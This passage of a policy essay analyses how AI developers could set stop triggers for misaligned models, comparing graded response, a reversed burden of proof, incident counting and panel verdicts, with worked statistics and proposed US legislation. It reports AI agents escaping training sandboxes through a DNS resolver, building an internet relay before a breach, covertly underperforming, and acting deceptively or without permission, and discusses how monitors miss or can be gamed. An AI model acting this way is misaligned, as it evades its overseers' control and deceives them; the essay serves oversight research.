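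A company cannot fully solve this by itself, because it can withdraw any access it grants voluntarily. Anthropic's legislative proposals from June contain a stronger arrangement. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators would be rated and assigned to developers, so that companies could not choose the most lenient one.

### Letting the government block a model

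Those June proposals would also let the government block a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation to the transparency that California and New York already require. Developers would have to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days.

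In November Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

thezvi supports the general direction but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. The leading companies already test their models, and he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant developer could not game. He cites Anthropic's separate compliance document as evidence that even a relatively careful company will write one version for the law and another for itself. Calvin raised a different problem with a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In his reading,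 it would have set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model, while overriding significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A power to block models is worth little if the government must first prove a degree of danger that the available evidence can rarely establish.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

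| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

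Schiff's bill would largely remove the need for a trigger at the point of release. The developer would have to get permission to go ahead, rather than a critic having to show that something had gone wrong. In the grey zone Karnofsky describes, where nobody can show that the risk is either low or high, this difference would determine whether the model is released. But approval before release would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

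Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have a better chance of noticing such a model, and the company could not end their access if it disliked their findings. They would still need enough expertise to interpret what they saw, and a clear way to reach someone with the power to stop the work. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but Amodei warned in September that agents capable of taking over much of the internet might be 6 to 12 months away.

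## Designs that combine an early alarm with a clear line

A developer can use both kinds of trigger in one commitment. Weak signals can start a quick, limited response, while a more burdensome response depends on a clearly defined condition. Since July 2026, OpenAI has adopted versions of two such designs: graded response and a reversed burden of proof. No leading developer appears to have adopted a counting rule or a panel verdict as a trigger for its misalignment commitments.

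| Design | Inputs | Rule | Action | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | Monitor alerts and defined incidents | Weak alarms lead to cheap steps, clear events to costly ones | Anything from a closer look to withdrawal | Staff repeat the cheap step and never reach the costly one |
| Reversed burden of proof | Top-priority alerts | Pause unless staff can show in time that the alert is false | Pause the affected activity | The monitor misses the behaviour, or staff call a real alert harmless |
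| Counting rule | Dated incidents with severity scores | Three or more in a month | Pause the model for an outside review | Better monitoring raises the count |
| Panel verdict | Whatever evidence the panel can get | The panel votes to stop, on a fixed date and by a published method | Stop until a later verdict clears the model | The developer influences who sits on the panel |

### Graded response

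The decision rule lets weaker evidence justify a less burdensome step, so a developer can respond to sensitive alarms with steps it can easily reverse and save the burdensome ones for clear events.

The earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, shows what this might achieve. The aggregate trigger flagged 80 dangerous models and 135 safe ones. Suppose it now leads only to a short pause, which costs 2 percent as much as stopping the model, while staff search the logs for a clear event. The incident trigger still catches 30 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and the searches uncover clear events in another 25 dangerous models and 3 safe ones. (F is again the cost of stopping a safe model.)

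| Out of 1,000 models | Incident trigger alone | Aggregate trigger alone | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped, if developers always act | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Cost of false alarms and pauses | 9F | 135F | 16F |
| Dangerous models stopped, at realistic response rates | 27 | 32 | 50 |

The last row uses the earlier response rates of 90 and 40 percent, on the assumption that developers always carry out the minor pause. Graded response then stops the largest number of dangerous models, but this result depends on the searches finding something. If the dangerous models had hidden their traces, developers would stop the same 30 as before and would also have to carry out 215 pauses.

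OpenAI's detection system works in a similar way. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from this layer to catch more real problems. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent reconstructs what happened in the cases the reviewer flags. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitors can raise an alert or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk.

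In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also promised severity-based thresholds for misalignment during reinforcement learning. These would determine whether to contain the model immediately, correct the behaviour during the run, or correct it before the next run. OpenAI did not give the thresholds, so an outsider could not use them to argue that a run should have stopped.

A graded response can get stuck on its least disruptive step. OpenAI's rebuild of the compromised service in July, for example, kept agents off the internet for only about a day after testing restarted. The same could happen with a monitor that OpenAI built for models working on long tasks, which pauses the session and alerts the user, who can continue if the alarm seems false. The pause causes little disruption, but a user with a deadline may just click "continue". A developer could guard against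 this by requiring staff to answer a stated question before restarting, such as how the agents got out, and by making a second alarm of the same kind lead to a stronger step.

### A reversed burden of proof

Under OpenAI's August procedure for its most serious alerts, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under most commitments, by contrast, someone has to show that a model is dangerous before the developer must stop it.

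Suppose 100 such alerts arrive, 20 of them real, and within 30 minutes staff can correctly classify half of the real alerts and half of the false ones. If staff had to prove danger before stopping an activity, they would stop 10 of the real cases and let the other 10 continue. If they instead had to prove safety before letting it continue, they would stop all 20, but they would also pause 40 harmless activities whose alerts they could not classify in time. Those pauses are acceptable if each lasts an afternoon.

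When OpenAI announced the procedure, the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covered all use with tools. OpenAI said the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models to produce output, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The monitoring uses this compute whether or not an alarm ever sounds.

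The wording leaves staff some room to continue an experiment after an alert. OpenAI "expects" a pause, and the technical report says responders to the most severe alerts have the option to end the experiment. "False positive" is also ambiguous. The alert on 27 June was accurate, but staff could dismiss a similar one as false because a hacking test is supposed to involve hacking. The rule would be harder to evade if "false" meant only that the flagged activity had not happened.

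OpenAI planned to settle some of this in a wider protocol. It would set severity levels for behaviour such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify a response for each. It would also define who has the right to pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

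#### The September escape

An incident on 20 September tested the procedure. OpenAI had given an agent in a training run only a stored copy of the web to search. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent found that the environment's DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses, could reach the public internet. It used this route to ask an outside chatbot for the capital of France. After receiving an answer, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from its task.

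The monitoring worked well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that it flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was a top-priority alert, as an escape to the internet presumably should be, they stopped the run about two hours late.

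That delay would have mattered less in July. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. Even a response as slow as September's would have left more than 27 hours before the breach. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying the same incident.

OpenAI later took the larger step of pausing all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, because its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour.

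A developer can write a useful trigger by listing the assumptions that its safety case depends on and promising to stop if any of them turns out to be false. The overall case is still a judgment, but an assumption such as "this model cannot reach the internet" is specific enough for an outsider with access to check. It can also turn out to be false long before anyone is harmed. A developer could weaken such a trigger by writing vague assumptions or leaving out the doubtful ones, so someone else should review the list.

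The burden was also on OpenAI when it came to restarting. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", though OpenAI alone judged whether it was confident. OpenAI said the halt lasted 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

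#### From an expectation to a switch

OpenAI has since made the procedure easier. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job receives an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Once a researcher or monitor orders a stop, the model's output for the job ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request.

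The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order to stop, so a faster switch would have helped in September only if someone had used it promptly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has in effect replaced the reversed burden of proof with an automatic incident trigger for that one event. This trigger will need regular testing, since OpenAI had expected the September run to stop automatically too.

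Every research job that uses a model as an agent now also needs an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the September escape, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an overview from 18 November, says that models also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

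Outsiders can verify little of this. They can see that OpenAI announced two large pauses, and they sometimes notice an agent's activity on somebody else's website, but they have no access to the alerts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often the system has ended jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

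An embedded evaluator could check compliance quite easily, because a rule with a time limit leaves good records. They would look up when each alert arrived, when staff decided, and what reason staff gave. Calculating the response rate, the share of unresolved alerts that led to a pause within 30 minutes, requires no alignment expertise. The rate would not account for anything the monitors missed, and OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's covert underperformance.

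### Counting incidents

A single minor incident may be bad luck, but several in a short time are harder to dismiss. Under a counting rule, a developer that records three or more incidents of a set severity with a model in a month must pause that model and bring in outside reviewers.

If the incidents are independent and average λ a month, the number in any one month follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare random events:

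> chance of three or more = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

Suppose a safe model averages 0.5 recorded incidents a month and a dangerous one averages 3. Better monitoring then doubles the share of incidents the developer notices, without changing how either model behaves.

| Model and monitoring | Average recorded a month | Chance of three or more | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, old monitoring | 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
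| Safe, better monitoring | 1 | 8% | 1.9% |
| Dangerous, old monitoring | 3 | 58% | 35% |
| Dangerous, better monitoring | 6 | 94% | 85% |

With the old monitoring, the rule works well. A dangerous model triggers it in 58 percent of months and has an 82 percent chance of triggering it at least once in two months. A safe model has about a one in six chance of triggering it within a year. Better monitoring raises that chance to 63 percent, so a developer that rightly improves its monitoring will probably have to pause a safe model as a result.

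Searching harder has raised incident counts in practice. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* notes that Anthropic found three incidents in a review prompted by OpenAI's report. A rule that counted incidents by discovery date would have triggered at once, although Anthropic's models had not suddenly become worse.

#### Correcting the count

The simplest correction is to raise the threshold as monitoring improves. If the rule required four incidents instead of three, the false-alarm rate with better monitoring would fall to 1.9 percent a month, close to the original 1.4 percent. The rule would catch a dangerous model in 85 percent of months, up from 58 percent originally. Better monitoring therefore improves the rule, as long as somebody adjusts the threshold.

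A developer could abuse such adjustments by blaming every rise in the count on better monitoring, so it should publish the formula in advance. For example, the threshold could be the lowest number that keeps false alarms below 2 percent a month. The developer also needs a separate measure of how much its monitoring has improved. It could plant simulated incidents and record what share the monitors catch. If that share rises from 40 to 80 percent, the recorded rate should double even if the model has not changed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, so the company already has some of the data it would need.

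A random sample offers another correction, because the developer can examine the same amount of activity in the same way each month. OpenAI already sends 5 percent of the activity that its first layer does not flag to the next layer for review, though frontier reinforcement learning and its staff's use of its Codex coding agent skip the first layer. If reviewers found two serious incidents in such a sample, the best estimate for all the unflagged activity would be 40. With so small a count, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to about 145, so the sample can show that monitors miss many incidents but not how many.

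The rule must also specify whether incidents count from the date they happened or the date they were disclosed. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six incidents at once, which would meet the rule twice over if the disclosure date counted. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates three of them to October 2025, April 2026 and August 2026, so the rule might not have been met in any month if the event date counted. The event date is better for judging a model's behaviour. Incidents found by searching old records should then count towards the month they happened. To avoid discouraging such searches, the developer could promise a review, and no automatic pause, for any past month that now meets the rule.

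Finally, incidents often share a cause. If they always came in threes, for example because one bad configuration affected three tests, an average of 0.5 a month would mean one cluster every six months. A safe model would then meet the rule in about 15 percent of months instead of 1.4 percent. Axios reported the UK AI Security Institute's 19 unsanctioned actions as a single total, but they occurred in 10 runs of one scenario, so an assessor could count 19, 10 or 1. The count is similarly unclear for one of the Claude incidents, in which a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems.

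Gomez and colleagues' criteria count incidents with the same root cause as one, and a counting rule could do the same. But a developer could then blame one contractor's mistake for a whole series of break-ins. It would be safer to combine incidents only when they involve both the same faulty setup and the same behaviour by the same model, and to let someone outside the company decide. The rule also needs an exception for a single very serious event, since a developer should not wait for a third incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face before acting.

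### A verdict on a fixed date

An independent panel can turn an overall judgment into a vote with a clear result. Suppose five members examine the evidence on the first day of each quarter, and each scores it by a method the panel published beforehand. Members vote to stop the model if their score passes a set level, and the developer must stop it if at least three vote to do so. Anyone can then read the verdict to tell whether the trigger has been met, without understanding the evidence.

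The panel could consider everything the developer knows. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A developer can cancel a release because of such evidence, even without an incident. In late September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes reporting that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and could keep using the underlying model for further training. A panel would more often be asking a company to do something it did not want to do.

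#### Who appoints the panel

If each member would vote to stop 70 percent of dangerous models and 15 percent of safe ones, the membership matters more than almost anything else about the design.

| Who sits on the panel | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five members who judge independently | 84% | 3% |
| Five members who always agree | 70% | 15% |
| Three independent members and two who never vote to stop | 34% | 0.3% |
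| Three independent members and two who always vote to stop | 97% | 39% |

A developer that could appoint two members who always side with it would reduce the panel's sensitivity from 84 to 34 percent, little better than the incident trigger in the earlier example. A critic of the industry with the same power would make the panel stop more than a third of safe models. Even without biased appointments, members will tend to make the same mistakes if they all rely on evidence that the developer selected.

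Existing bodies are not independent enough for this. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with independent oversight, but the committee does not publish binding verdicts using a method set in advance. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could write the scoring method, but it would be judging the companies that founded it. A public body could instead appoint the members, or draw them at random from a list of qualified people with no financial interest in AI companies. Political appointees might have their own biases.

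Part of the dispute shifts to who sits on the panel and how it scores. This is still an improvement if people settle those questions before they know which model the verdict will affect, because it is then harder to choose a method that favours a particular product. After the verdict, the developer can still say that the panel was wrong, but it can't plausibly deny that the trigger was met.

A method set in advance may also miss new kinds of evidence. A method written in early 2026 would probably have given no weight to a model quietly doing worse work on safety research. Members could vote freely on evidence the method does not cover, but the more often they do so, the more the verdict depends on who the members are.

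#### The wait between verdicts

If the panel gives verdicts quarterly, the average delay between new evidence and the next verdict is about 45 days. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board and internet access 46 days before the breach, so a quarterly panel would have had only about an even chance of giving a verdict in between. A developer could also time a training run or a release to fit between two verdicts. The panel could meet monthly, or hold an emergency session after any top-priority alert that staff could not explain. Emergency sessions would make the design less predictable, but its verdicts would be much less likely to come too late.

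### How the designs compare

| Design | Sensitivity | Legibility | Cost of a false alarm | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | High for the cheap steps, moderate for the costly ones | Low inside the company, good for clear events | Low at first | Weak unless repeated alarms force a stronger step |
| Reversed burden of proof | High for anything the monitors flag | Good for someone with access to the records | Low if pauses are short | Moderate, since staff can call an alert false |
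| Counting rule | Moderate, and poor for careful models | Good once people agree on what to count | Moderate | Weak unless outsiders classify the incidents |
| Panel verdict | Potentially the highest, but slow | Very good | High | Depends almost entirely on appointments and access |

The events before the Hugging Face breach show how much these ratings depend on the details. A graded response could have led OpenAI to pause the affected work in late May, 46 days before the breach. A reversed burden of proof could have stopped the hacking tests on 27 June, 14 days before it, if staff had been unable to dismiss an accurate alert. The events of 26 May alone might have met the counting rule. That day, agents reached the internet, created the repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there through which they could reach other sites. But an assessor who grouped these by cause might have counted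 only one or two incidents. A panel reporting on 1 July could have given ten days' warning if somebody had told it what the agents were doing.

A developer could combine all four designs in one clause:

A top-priority alert pauses the affected job until staff record evidence that the alert was false. Three alerts without such evidence in a month, or one confirmed break-in, suspend the model until an independent panel clears it.

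This design uses the panel only to approve a restart, a task that suits it better than deciding when to stop. The model is already idle, so a slow verdict costs the developer money but does not endanger the public. That cost also gives the developer a strong reason to hand over the evidence quickly. However, the panel would face pressure to clear a profitable model, and the count of unexplained alerts would need the same corrections as any other count.

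A strict clause of this kind would also put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals did not adopt it. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability and show that their safeguards are sufficient before exceeding them. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but it indicates a model's capability and provides little evidence about whether the model is misaligned. Developers would still have to agree on how good their monitoring must be at each level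 and who checks it.
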